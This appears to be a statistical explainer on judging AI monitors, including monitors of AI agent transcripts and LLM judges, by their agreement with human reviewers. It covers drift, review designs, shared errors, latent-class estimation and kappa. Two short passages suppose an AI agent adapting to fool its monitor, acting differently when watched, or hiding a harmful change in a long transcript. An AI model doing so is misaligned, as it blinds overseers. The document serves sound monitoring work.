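# Agreement with Human Reviewers as a Health Signal for AI Monitors

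## How human agreement is used to check an AI monitor

An AI monitor is a model that examines a stream of items, such as social media posts, medical scans or records of what another AI system has done, and gives each one a verdict, usually "flag" or "pass". Monitors make mistakes, so the organisations that run them have people judge some of the same items. The agreement rate is the share of these items on which the monitor and the person give the same verdict. Many operators treat this rate as a sign of the monitor's health, leaving the monitor alone while the rate holds steady and investigating when it drops.

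Gaggle, a program that American schools use to scan students' accounts for signs of violence or self-harm, is one such monitor. Over ten months it sent the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts. Fortune (2025) reported that school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 set off by students' homework. The officials therefore agreed with the monitor on little more than a third of what it flagged. It is hard to tell from this figure alone whether that is a poor result, and the figure does not show how many students in real trouble wrote something that Gaggle did not flag.

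### Verdicts in a two-by-two table

Sorting the verdicts into a four-cell table, by what the monitor did and what the item really was, shows what is missing. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommends the same table to makers of diagnostic tests.

Take a hypothetical monitor that reads 100,000 transcripts a week, each the record of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) at work. AI companies run monitors of this sort on their internal agents and send the flagged transcripts to people, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Suppose that 1% of the transcripts contain a true violation, and that the monitor flags 90% of the violations and passes 98% of the harmless transcripts.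 A week then looks like this:

| | True violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 900 (hits) | 1,980 (false alarms) | 2,880 |
| Monitor passes | 100 (misses) | 97,020 (correct passes) | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are true violations, here 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true violations that the monitor flags, 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it passes, 97,020 of 99,000, or 98%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations, 900 of 2,880, or 31.25%. Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the table, while precision uses the top row.

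The monitor catches nine violations in ten and wrongly flags one harmless transcript in fifty. More than two-thirds of its flags are still false alarms, because harmless transcripts outnumber violations 99 to 1. A school district therefore can't tell whether its monitor is good just from finding that most of its alerts are false alarms.

Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is a common single measure of how well a monitor distinguishes violations from harmless items. Here it is 0.88. A monitor that flags violations and harmless items at the same rate has a J of zero, and according to the FDA guidance, a test with this property has no diagnostic value.

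If a reviewer who never errs reads every transcript, the reviewer and the monitor will agree on the 900 hits and the 97,020 correct passes, and disagree on the 100 misses and the 1,980 false alarms. They agree on 97,920 of the 100,000 transcripts, an agreement rate of 97.92%. Nearly all of these agreements are on harmless transcripts that both pass.

Filling in the table's columns requires knowing the truth about each item. In practice, a verdict called the reference label stands in for the truth. The FDA reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a "reference standard", the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. When a test's maker compares it with anything less, the calculations are the same but the results are called "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", because two tests can agree and both be wrong.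 A single reviewer's quick verdict on a transcript will usually fall short of a reference standard.

### How a monitor degrades

A monitor degrades when it becomes less able to tell violations from harmless items, whatever the cause. This can happen even if nobody changes the monitor, because its inputs can change. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) tell hospitals to expect a fixed algorithm's performance to decline over time as scanners and imaging protocols change, software updates alter the noise in the images, and the patient population shifts. A monitor of AI agents would face the same problem when a company gives its agents new tools and the transcripts stop resembling those the monitor was trained on.

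Statisticians divide such drift into three kinds, which Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, define for clinical AI:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between an input and its correct label stays as it was. A hospital that begins to treat older patients is an example.
- Label shift is a change in the base rate while violations and harmless items each look the way they did before. Flu cases rise every winter, but a case of flu looks much the same.
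- Concept drift is a change in the relation itself, so that the same input now has a different correct label, as when new medical guidelines redefine a condition.

Drift does not always make a monitor less accurate. Pure label shift changes how many violations the monitor sees but not what kinds, so its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Covariate shift does harm only if it brings in items the monitor handles poorly.

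Unlike scanners, people who post forbidden content try to fool the algorithm. They learn which wordings pass and use those, so sensitivity falls while specificity may not change. When the monitor watches an AI agent, the agent itself could adapt in this way. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists deceptive behaviour as a barrier to security monitoring, because a system could act differently if it is aware of being monitored.

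Policy can also change. When an operator redefines what counts as a violation, a monitor that still applies the old definition will miss some cases that it was previously right to pass. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, study this problem in "LLM judges", language models that score the output of other AI systems. They define "judge drift" as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the human policy it is meant to apply, and they trace it to changes in users' behaviour, the policy or the mix of cases.

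Finally, somebody may replace part of the monitor. Brady and colleagues describe a commercial breast-screening AI whose update substantially changed the share of women it flagged for further examination, so users had to reset the decision threshold to keep its accuracy clinically acceptable. Operators who rent a model from a provider may not hear about such a change. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a new version of an LLM judge, or an edit to its prompt, can change its scores without notice. Operators then cannot tell from an alarm alone whether the system under evaluation got worse or the judge changed. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns that even a prompt edit meant only to clarify the wording can shift the balance between missed violations and false alarms. She therefore asks operators to test such edits against expert labels and to recalibrate whenever the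 model generation, the rubric (the written criteria for a verdict), the domain or the response format changes.

### Why operators watch agreement

The direct way to catch any of this would be to fill in the two-by-two table again every week, but operators seldom can. Dolin and colleagues write that true labels after deployment are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable, and Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants named the lack of good reference data as an obstacle to measuring performance. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a further difficulty in medicine, where the AI's recommendation may change the outcome that would have been used to check it. If doctors treat a patient because of a warning and the patient stays well, the warning may have been either correct or unnecessary. A violation that the monitor misses may also never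 be discovered.

Reviewers' decisions are already on record. School officials have to decide what to do about each alert anyway. Radiologists write a report on each scan whether or not an algorithm has read it, and Brady and colleagues accept comparison with that report, where possible, as a surrogate measure of the algorithm's accuracy. Counting how often the reviewers' existing decisions match the monitor's takes almost no extra work.

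Netflix uses agreement with human raters to decide when its LLM judges need retuning. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check the short texts telling viewers why the service recommends a title. During the company's experiments, the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of these a week, too many for people to read, while human raters labelled about 300. When agreement between judge and raters falls below a threshold, the system starts to retune the judge's rubric, and a person reviews the result before it goes live.

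Kleinkop and colleagues automate the trigger in a similar way. Their software computes an error statistic from the gaps between the judge's scores and the human scores over a window of the most recent feedback, and it starts revising the judge's prompt when the statistic reaches a set limit. Their experiments used annotations already in the dataset as feedback. They acknowledge that this leaves out the delay, noise, disagreement and cost of real feedback, all of which an operator relying on the trigger would face. Their definition of judge drift also assumes, without the evidence this needs, that loss of agreement is the fault itself rather than a possible symptom of one.

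### Three ways to review

What an agreement rate measures depends on how items reach the reviewer. Sighted review of flags takes the least reading. "Sighted" means that reviewers know the monitor's verdict before they judge, which they can hardly avoid when the flag is why they were given the item. The Lawrence officials worked this way. In the example, a team would read 2,880 transcripts a week instead of 100,000, and would confirm 900 of them if its members never erred. Their agreement rate would then be 31.25%, which is the monitor's precision.

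In a blind review of a random sample, the operator draws items from the whole stream, flagged or not, and reviewers judge them without seeing the monitor's verdict. Perfect reviewers would on average agree with the healthy monitor on 97.92% of such a sample. The drawback is that reviewers spend most of their time on harmless transcripts, which make up 99 of every 100 they read. Operators can add a second stage for disputed items. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the judge and a first reviewer label each sampled conversation independently, and another reviewer looks at both labels and decides only if the two disagree.

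In review on appeal, the people affected by a verdict choose which items are reviewed. When a user appeals the monitor's removal of a post, a reviewer, who normally knows which decision is under appeal, upholds or reverses it. The agreement rate is the share of appealed verdicts that reviewers uphold. It cannot be computed from the two-by-two table, because it depends on who appeals and how strong their cases are.

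Flag review and random sampling thus give agreement rates of 31.25% and 97.92% for the same monitor in the same week, with the same faultless reviewers. Both figures are correct, but comparing agreement rates between operators, or before and after one operator changes its procedure, requires knowing which review method produced each rate.

### From steady agreement to a healthy monitor

Within a single design, operators look at the trend more than the level. They reason that agreement is steady, so the monitor is healthy. "Steady" here means that the rate stays within its usual week-to-week variation, and "healthy" that the monitor tells violations from harmless items as well as it did when the operator last validated it. The reverse reading, that a fall in agreement means a degraded monitor, is what sets off retuning at Netflix, and it leans on most of the same assumptions. The step from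 steady agreement to a healthy monitor needs five:

1. Reviewers judge independently. Their verdicts depend on the item and would have been the same had the monitor decided otherwise, so that a mistake by the monitor can meet with disagreement.
2. The reviewed items are representative. The monitor errs on them as often, and in the same ways, as it does on the whole stream, including everything it passes.
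3. The base rate is stable. Overall agreement averages the monitor's performance on violations and on harmless items, and a comparison between two weeks takes for granted that the two groups keep the same weights.
4. Reviewers are accurate and constant. Their verdicts are good enough to serve as reference labels, and their standards do not move from one week to the next.
5. There are enough cases. The reviewed items must include enough violations for a real loss of sensitivity to stand out from chance, and a random sample of 300 transcripts from the example would contain about three.

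## Theory: what agreement owes to the errors of monitor and reviewer

Even in blind review of a random sample, the cleanest of the three review methods, the agreement rate depends on the reviewers as much as on the monitor. To express this relation as a formula, let p be the base rate, s and c the monitor's sensitivity and specificity, and t and d the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Assume for now that, among true violations, the reviewer is no more likely to miss those the monitor missed than those it caught, and that, among harmless items, the reviewer is no more likely to flag those the monitor flagged than those it passed. Their errors are then independent within each group.

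### The agreement formula

Among the violations, the monitor flags a share s and the reviewer a share t. If their errors are independent, both flag a share st and both pass a share (1 − s)(1 − t). These joint misses count as agreement, although both verdicts are wrong. Among the harmless items, both pass a share cd and both flag a share (1 − c)(1 − d), and these joint false alarms count as agreement too. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the agreement rate A:

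A = p[st + (1 − s)(1 − t)] + (1 − p)[cd + (1 − c)(1 − d)]

If the reviewer never errs, t and d are both 1 and the formula reduces to ps + (1 − p)c, the share of transcripts the monitor gets right. In the running example, this is 97.92%. A fallible reviewer might catch 80% of violations and pass 97% of harmless transcripts. If this reviewer read all 100,000 transcripts, the reviewer and the same monitor would both flag 720 of the 1,000 violations and both miss 20. They would both pass about 94,109 of the 99,000 harmless transcripts and both flag about 59. Their agreement rate would be 94.9%.

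The formula also shows that if the monitor's sensitivity drops and nothing else changes, agreement falls by p(2t − 1) times that drop. When the monitor newly misses a violation, the reviewer flags it with probability t, which turns an agreement into a disagreement, and misses it with probability 1 − t, which turns a disagreement into an agreement. The expected net loss is t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1 agreements per newly missed violation, and the factor p is there because only violations are affected.

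Both factors can be small. Suppose the monitor's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, so that it misses five times as many violations. At a base rate of 1%, agreement falls by 0.4 percentage points with a perfect reviewer and by 0.24 points with the fallible one. If one item in five were a violation, the same loss of sensitivity would lower agreement with the fallible reviewer by 4.8 points, which an operator would probably notice.

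Agreement with a reviewer who catches exactly half the violations gives no signal, because 2t − 1 is zero. If the reviewer catches fewer than half, 2t − 1 is negative, and agreement rises as the monitor gets worse at finding violations. This could happen where violations are hard for people to see, such as when an AI agent hides a harmful change in a long transcript.

### When errors offset each other

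The monitor's specificity affects agreement much more than its sensitivity does. A change in specificity changes agreement by (1 − p)(2d − 1) times as much, and at a base rate of 1% the factor 1 − p is 0.99. With a perfect reviewer, a one-point gain in specificity therefore offsets a 99-point loss in sensitivity. With the fallible reviewer, it would offset a 155-point loss, though sensitivity can fall by at most 100 points.

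Suppose the provider of the monitor's underlying model releases an update that makes the monitor flag fewer transcripts of every kind. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, while specificity rises from 98% to 99%. Each week the monitor misses 500 violations instead of 100 and raises 990 false alarms instead of 1,980. A perfect reviewer who read everything would disagree with it on 1,490 transcripts instead of 2,080, so agreement would rise from 97.92% to 98.51%. With the fallible reviewer, agreement would rise from 94.9% to 95.6%.

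| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Agreement, perfect reviewer | Agreement, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 98% | 0.88 | 97.92% | 94.9% |
| After the update | 50% | 99% | 0.49 | 98.51% | 95.6% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 0 | 99.00% | 96.2% |
| Never errs | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 96.8% |

A monitor that has stopped flagging agrees with both reviewers more often than the healthy monitor does. With the fallible reviewer, its agreement rate differs from a perfect monitor's by only 0.6 points.

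An operator for whom false alarms are a serious problem might prefer the updated monitor, while one who needs violations caught would not, yet both would see the same reassuring agreement rate. Reviewing only the flagged items would not reveal the problem either, because precision also rises, from 31.25% to 33.6%. A separate count of disagreements on true violations would reveal it, but someone would have to know which items are true violations.

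### When the reviewer is wrong

The formula treats the monitor and the reviewer symmetrically, so a shift in the reviewer's error rates can change agreement just as a shift in the monitor's can. If the fallible reviewer's specificity slips from 97% to 96%, agreement with the healthy monitor falls by 0.95 percentage points, about four times as much as it falls when the monitor loses 40 points of sensitivity. An operator who investigates the monitor because of the larger drop will be looking for a fault that isn't there.

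Reviewer error also limits the agreement a good monitor can reach. A perfect monitor agrees with the reviewer only when the reviewer is right, which is on 96.8% of items. Any monitor that scores higher must be repeating some of the reviewer's mistakes. Netflix retunes its LLM judges when they agree too little with human raters. This is risky because some of the regained agreement may come from copying the raters' errors.

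The distortion is worse when operators measure the monitor's sensitivity against the reviewer's verdicts. The fallible reviewer flags 800 true violations and 2,970 harmless transcripts a week. A perfect monitor flags the same 800 but none of the 2,970, so it appears to catch only 21% of the 3,770 "violations". *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives the general rule that analysts overestimate how many cases a new test misses if they wrongly assume that the standard test produces no false positives. Its example is the computer diagnosis of the time, which looked worse than it was when researchers took the physician's diagnosis as correct.

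Recent tests of AI in physics show that even leading experts can make errors that cause an AI's correct answers to be marked wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested several AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, who also supplied their own solutions. They first marked several of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong. When they went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each case the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

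*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger audit. Physicists re-examined questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, only 4 of 152 such cases were real mistakes by the model. The rest came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit because the model had written a rope's tension in an algebraically equivalent form.

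These AI systems were solving problems, not monitoring, but the expert's solution had the same role as a reviewer's verdict. As the AI gets better, the human is wrong in a larger share of disagreements. In the running example, the fallible reviewer is already wrong in 61% of disagreements with the healthy monitor. Most reviewers of transcripts or posts also have far less time per item than a physicist has for a research problem.

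On these benchmarks, the physicists audited only the questions where the model's answers had failed to match the reference. If the model and the reference shared a mistake, the graders would have marked the answer correct, and the audit would have missed the error.

### Shared errors

The analysis so far assumes that monitor and reviewer err independently. Even blind review does not guarantee this, because the same difficult item can mislead both. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of statistical methods for fallible medical judgments, Walter and Irwig (1988) describe two common causes of shared errors. One is that errors collect on borderline patients, while other patients are plainly ill or plainly well. The other is that clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients, and a monitor that learned from its reviewers' past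 labels has, in effect, had training similar to theirs.

Shared errors add a term to the formula. Suppose the monitor and reviewer both flag a share st + k₁ of violations and a share (1 − c)(1 − d) + k₀ of harmless items. If each judge's error rates stay the same, every extra item that both flag is matched by an extra item that both pass, so agreement rises by 2pk₁ + 2(1 − p)k₀.

If the healthy monitor and the fallible reviewer keep the same error rates but their mistakes overlap as much as possible, the reviewer misses all 100 of the violations the monitor misses, plus another 100, and wrongly flags all 1,980 of the monitor's false alarms, plus another 990. They disagree on only 1,090 transcripts, so agreement rises from 94.9% with independent errors to 98.9%. The monitor is right on 97.9% of transcripts, so agreement now overstates its accuracy.

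Then suppose the operator replaces this monitor with a perfect one. The new monitor shares none of the reviewer's mistakes, so each mistake counts as a disagreement. The reviewer misses 200 violations and raises 2,970 false alarms, so agreement falls from 98.9% to 96.8%. An operator who read the fall as degradation might well go back to the old monitor.

A monitor's improvement can look like a decline even when its errors only partly overlap with the reviewer's. Agreement falls whenever the monitor corrects more mistakes it shared with the reviewer than mistakes it made alone. Corrections of shared mistakes are especially likely when a new model is better than its reviewers at the items that people find hard.

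Using a second language model as the reviewer does not remove the problem. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 language models judged feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs. Most of the judges reliably accepted correct feedback but rarely rejected incorrect feedback, so they nearly always agreed with the model that wrote it. An operator who saw only the agreement rate could wrongly conclude that the feedback was good.

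### Items without a single right verdict

The formula treats every item as either a violation or harmless, but some are neither. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) distinguishes two reasons. A task is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to answer it, as when a transcript shows an agent deleting a file but not whether the user asked for it. A task is vague if the concept itself is poorly defined, as when a policy forbids "manipulative" replies without defining the term.

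Reviewers usually have to choose one verdict even when several are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. For example, a rater who thinks a comment could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic marks both. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people interpret the task, lapses of attention, and the choice a rater makes when forced to pick one of several reasonable answers. All three affect the agreement rate, but only lapses of attention are reviewer errors in the sense of the formula.

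People and language models may resolve ambiguous cases differently. Suppose that 2% of transcripts could reasonably be judged either way, and that the monitor flags all of them while the reviewers pass them. This disagreement lowers agreement by two percentage points, though neither side has made a mistake. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by their forced-choice agreement with people performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets.

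That result concerns the choice between judges at one point in time. When an operator tracks agreement over time, a fixed share of doubtful items lowers agreement throughout but doesn't change the trend. If that share grows from 2% to 3%, perhaps because agents have begun a new kind of task that the policy does not cover, agreement drops by a full percentage point even though the monitor still recognises clear violations as well as before. The right response is then to clarify the policy, since retuning the monitor would not address the cause.

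Two judges can also disagree because they have different evidence. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) compared an automatic release check for a marketing assistant with an LLM judge on 60 cases. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.13 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), because the two had different jobs. The release check caught slow responses and requests sent to the wrong component, which the judge could not see in the text, while the judge caught poor content that the release check missed.

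Reviewers may also change their standards as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's output as good or bad while building automatic checks for it. The model's task was to extract entity names from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and argue that people cannot fully settle their criteria before judging some outputs.

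Some participants went back and changed earlier grades, while one twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous ones. This kind of consistency keeps an agreement rate steady, but the rate then includes verdicts the reviewer no longer believes.

The study was small, and its participants made up their criteria as they went along. Trained reviewers with a written policy probably drift less. But even a small drift would matter, because a one-point change in reviewer specificity moves agreement in the example by almost one point. Drift towards leniency can also hide a failing monitor, because reviewers who flag less will agree more with a monitor that flags less.

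### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

If agreement depends on the error rates of both judges, an operator would do better to estimate those rates directly. Walter and Irwig recommend this over any index of agreement wherever feasible. The methods they review use latent-class models, which treat each item's true class as unknown (latent) and estimate the error rates and base rate that best explain the pattern of verdicts.

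The verdicts of one monitor and one reviewer are not enough to determine the five unknowns p, s, c, t and d. Each sample falls into one of four cells: both flag it, both pass it, only the monitor flags it, or only the reviewer flags it. The four shares must add up to 100%, so the data contain only three independent numbers. Many different combinations of monitor and reviewer therefore fit the same data equally well, and collecting more samples does not help.

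Adding a third judge provides as many independent numbers as unknowns. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, and the seven unknowns are the base rate and two error rates for each judge. An operator could add the third judge by having two reviewers judge each sampled item blind, alongside the monitor.

The standard way to do the calculation comes from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The method starts with a rough guess about each item, such as the majority verdict, and treats these guesses as true to estimate how often each judge errs. It then uses the error rates to revise the probability that each item is a violation, giving more weight to the judges who seem more reliable, and repeats the two steps until the figures stop changing. One of the paper's datasets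 came from five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery. According to the user's guide for Stan, a statistical modelling program, the model extends easily to cases where not every rater judges every item, as is normal in a review team.

Walter and Irwig apply the approach to three radiologists who independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung's lining. Going by the published counts, each pair of readers agreed on 93% to 96% of the X-rays, but under the model the readers missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of the true cases. Only about 5% of the men had the condition, so most of the agreement was on healthy lungs, as in the transcript example. The estimates of missed cases are imprecise. The 24% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 45%. An operator would need many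 more true cases than these readers had to detect monthly changes in a monitor's sensitivity.

Hui and Walter showed that two judges are enough to estimate error rates if they judge two populations with different base rates. Each population provides three independent numbers, six in all. If the judges' error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two base rates. Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from an American school district, where it estimated a base rate of 3%, and a sanatorium, where it estimated 72%. The method estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

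A monitor's operator could try the same with two streams, say transcripts from routine tasks and transcripts from tasks known to cause trouble. The method needs four things to be true:

- The base rates in the two streams differ. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* (2023), researchers studying a parasitic disease in African livestock had planned to compare slaughtered and live animals. The two groups turned out to have similar rates of infection, so they had to merge them and rely on prior assumptions about the tests.
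- Each judge is equally accurate in both streams. This is doubtful for a monitor, because the streams with more violations may also contain harder ones.
- At least one judge is known to do better than chance. Otherwise the data fit equally well if every verdict is reversed.
- The judges' errors are independent once the truth about an item is given.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests that work on unrelated principles, such as an X-ray and a blood test. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* (2022) does not assume it for two antibody tests that measure the same biological process, and adds terms for shared errors to its model. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests* (2021) also adds such terms in a study of brucellosis. Each added term is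 another unknown to estimate from the data or prior knowledge.

Operators also cannot fix the calculation by using the reviews they already have. If reviewers see only what the monitor flags, the items it passes have no human verdicts to compare. Walter and Irwig conclude that designs in which an early result decides who receives the next test are generally inadequate for a first assessment of accuracy.

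When judges share errors but the statistical model assumes they are independent, it underestimates their error rates because it treats their extra agreement as evidence of skill. Walter and Irwig point out that a judge who does not share the common errors can then look like the least skilled of the group. The second radiologist in the X-ray study had the highest estimated error rates, but the figures would also fit if the other two were making the same mistakes. Data from three judges are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Four or more judges allow a statistical test of independence, though it may have little power to detect a violation. If an operator compared two monitors built on similar language models with one careful human reviewer, the statistical model could wrongly give the human the highest error rates.

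## Theory: how a changing base rate moves agreement statistics

When violations are rare, two judges who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. The usual correction subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) describes Cohen's kappa as the most common statistic of this kind. Kappa needs only the verdicts of one monitor and one reviewer, so an operator can compute it without the third judge or second stream that latent-class methods require.

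### Cohen's kappa

Suppose the monitor flags a share q of the reviewed items and the reviewer flags a share r. If both kept these flag rates but chose the items at random, they would both flag a share qr and both pass a share (1 − q)(1 − r). The sum of the two is the chance agreement E. Kappa is the part of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that the judges actually cover, where A is the agreement rate as before:

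E = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa is 1 if the judges agree on everything, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

In the running example, the monitor flags 2.88% of transcripts and a reviewer who never errs flags 1%. They would agree by chance on 96.18% of transcripts, almost all of which neither would flag. They actually agree on 97.92%, which is 1.74 percentage points above chance out of a possible 3.82, so kappa is 0.46.

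*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives Landis and Koch's scale for interpreting kappa, on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries are arbitrary. Agreement is therefore only "moderate" for a monitor that catches 90% of violations and passes 98% of harmless transcripts.

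### Two paradoxes

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two ways in which kappa can surprise someone who has seen the agreement rate. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate both with tables of 100 items:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both pass | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags and passes about equal | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Mostly flags | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
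| Similar flag rates (60% and 70%) | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.13 |
| Different flag rates (60% and 30%) | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 0.26 |

The first paradox is that high agreement can come with a low kappa. The judges agree on 85 items in each of the top two rows, but in the row where both flag most items, chance alone would produce 78% agreement instead of 50%, which lowers kappa. The same happens when both judges pass most items, which is normal for a monitor.

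The second paradox is that judges who flag at different rates can get a higher kappa than judges who flag at about the same rate. In the bottom two rows, both pairs agree 60% of the time, but kappa is twice as high for the pair whose flagging rates differ more. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the effect.

When violations are rare, kappa also depends on whether the monitor or the reviewer flags more transcripts. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 transcripts are violations and that the monitor disagrees with a faultless reviewer on 2,400. If half the disagreements are misses and half are false alarms, the two flag at the same rate and kappa is 0.75. Kappa is 0.79 if all the disagreements are false alarms and 0.67 if all are misses. An operator would probably accept this ordering, because the monitor catches every violation in the first case and only 52%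 in the second.

### What happens when violations become more common

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, traced the paradoxes to their source by writing kappa in terms of the base rate and the judges' error rates. Gwet assumed that each judge's sensitivity equals its specificity. Without that restriction, but still with independent errors, the formula becomes

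κ = 2p(1 − p)JₘJᵣ / [2p(1 − p)JₘJᵣ + D]

where p is the base rate, Jₘ and Jᵣ are Youden's J for the monitor and the reviewer, and D is the disagreement rate, 1 − A. As p approaches zero, so does kappa, however good the two judges are.

If the base rate in the running example rises from 1% to 5%, perhaps because the company has given its agents riskier tasks, p(1 − p) grows almost fivefold, from 0.0099 to 0.0475. Disagreement rises only slightly, from 2.08% to 2.40%. Kappa therefore rises from 0.46 to 0.78, although the monitor is only as good as before.

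Now let the monitor's sensitivity also fall from 90% to 50%, with specificity still at 98%. The table compares the healthy and the degraded monitor at both base rates, using a faultless reviewer:

| | Healthy, 1% | Degraded, 1% | Healthy, 5% | Degraded, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Precision | 31% | 20% | 70% | 57% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
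| Youden's J | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

At a fixed base rate, kappa is a useful warning because it falls when the monitor degrades, from 0.46 to 0.28 at a 1% base rate and from 0.78 to 0.51 at 5%. But if the monitor degrades while the base rate rises from 1% to 5% (the first and last columns), kappa rises from 0.46 to 0.51 and precision from 31% to 57%, even though the monitor goes from missing 100 violations a week to missing 2,500.

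The raw agreement rate does fall in this case, by 2.3 points, though a slip in the reviewers' specificity could cause the same fall.

The same pattern appears with the fallible reviewer from the earlier examples, who catches 80% of violations and passes 97% of harmless transcripts. Kappa starts at 0.21 and ends at 0.33, though it would reach 0.52 if only the base rate rose. The opposite error is also possible. If violations become rarer, kappa falls even when the monitor is working well, and an operator who retunes whenever kappa drops will retune it needlessly. In *The Problem with Kappa*, Powers (2012) argued to computational linguists, on the same grounds, that precision and similar measures cannot meaningfully rank systems unless both the base rate and the systems' flag rates are controlled.

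### Proposed repairs

In 1993, Byrt and colleagues proposed the simplest correction, the "prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa", or PABAK. Shankar and Bangdiwala give its formula as 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. This is what kappa would be if both judges flagged half of all items. PABAK doesn't depend on the flag rates, but it is only the agreement rate on a different scale, so it has all the same weaknesses, including a high score for a monitor that flags nothing.

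Byrt and colleagues also recommended publishing two other figures alongside kappa, and one of them, the bias index, is more useful here. It is the difference between the two judges' flag rates, which equals the difference between the two kinds of disagreement as a share of all items. With a faultless reviewer, the healthy monitor's flag rate is 1.9 percentage points above the reviewer's at a base rate of 1% and 1.4 points above at 5%. The degraded monitor's is 0.6 points below at 5%. The change of sign would show the operator that misses now outnumber false alarms, which kappa does not show.

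Gwet's own repair, called AC1, keeps the form of kappa but replaces the chance agreement E with

2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two flag rates. Gwet reasons that judges agree by chance only on items where at least one of them is guessing, and that careful judges guess on few items. On those items they would agree half the time. Gwet estimates the share of such items as 4π(1 − π), which is small when nearly all verdicts are the same. In Gwet's example, two raters both put 118 of 125 people in the same category and disagreed about the other seven. An older relative of kappa, Scott's pi, comes out slightly negative for these data despite 94.4% agreement, and Gwet considers this plainly wrong.

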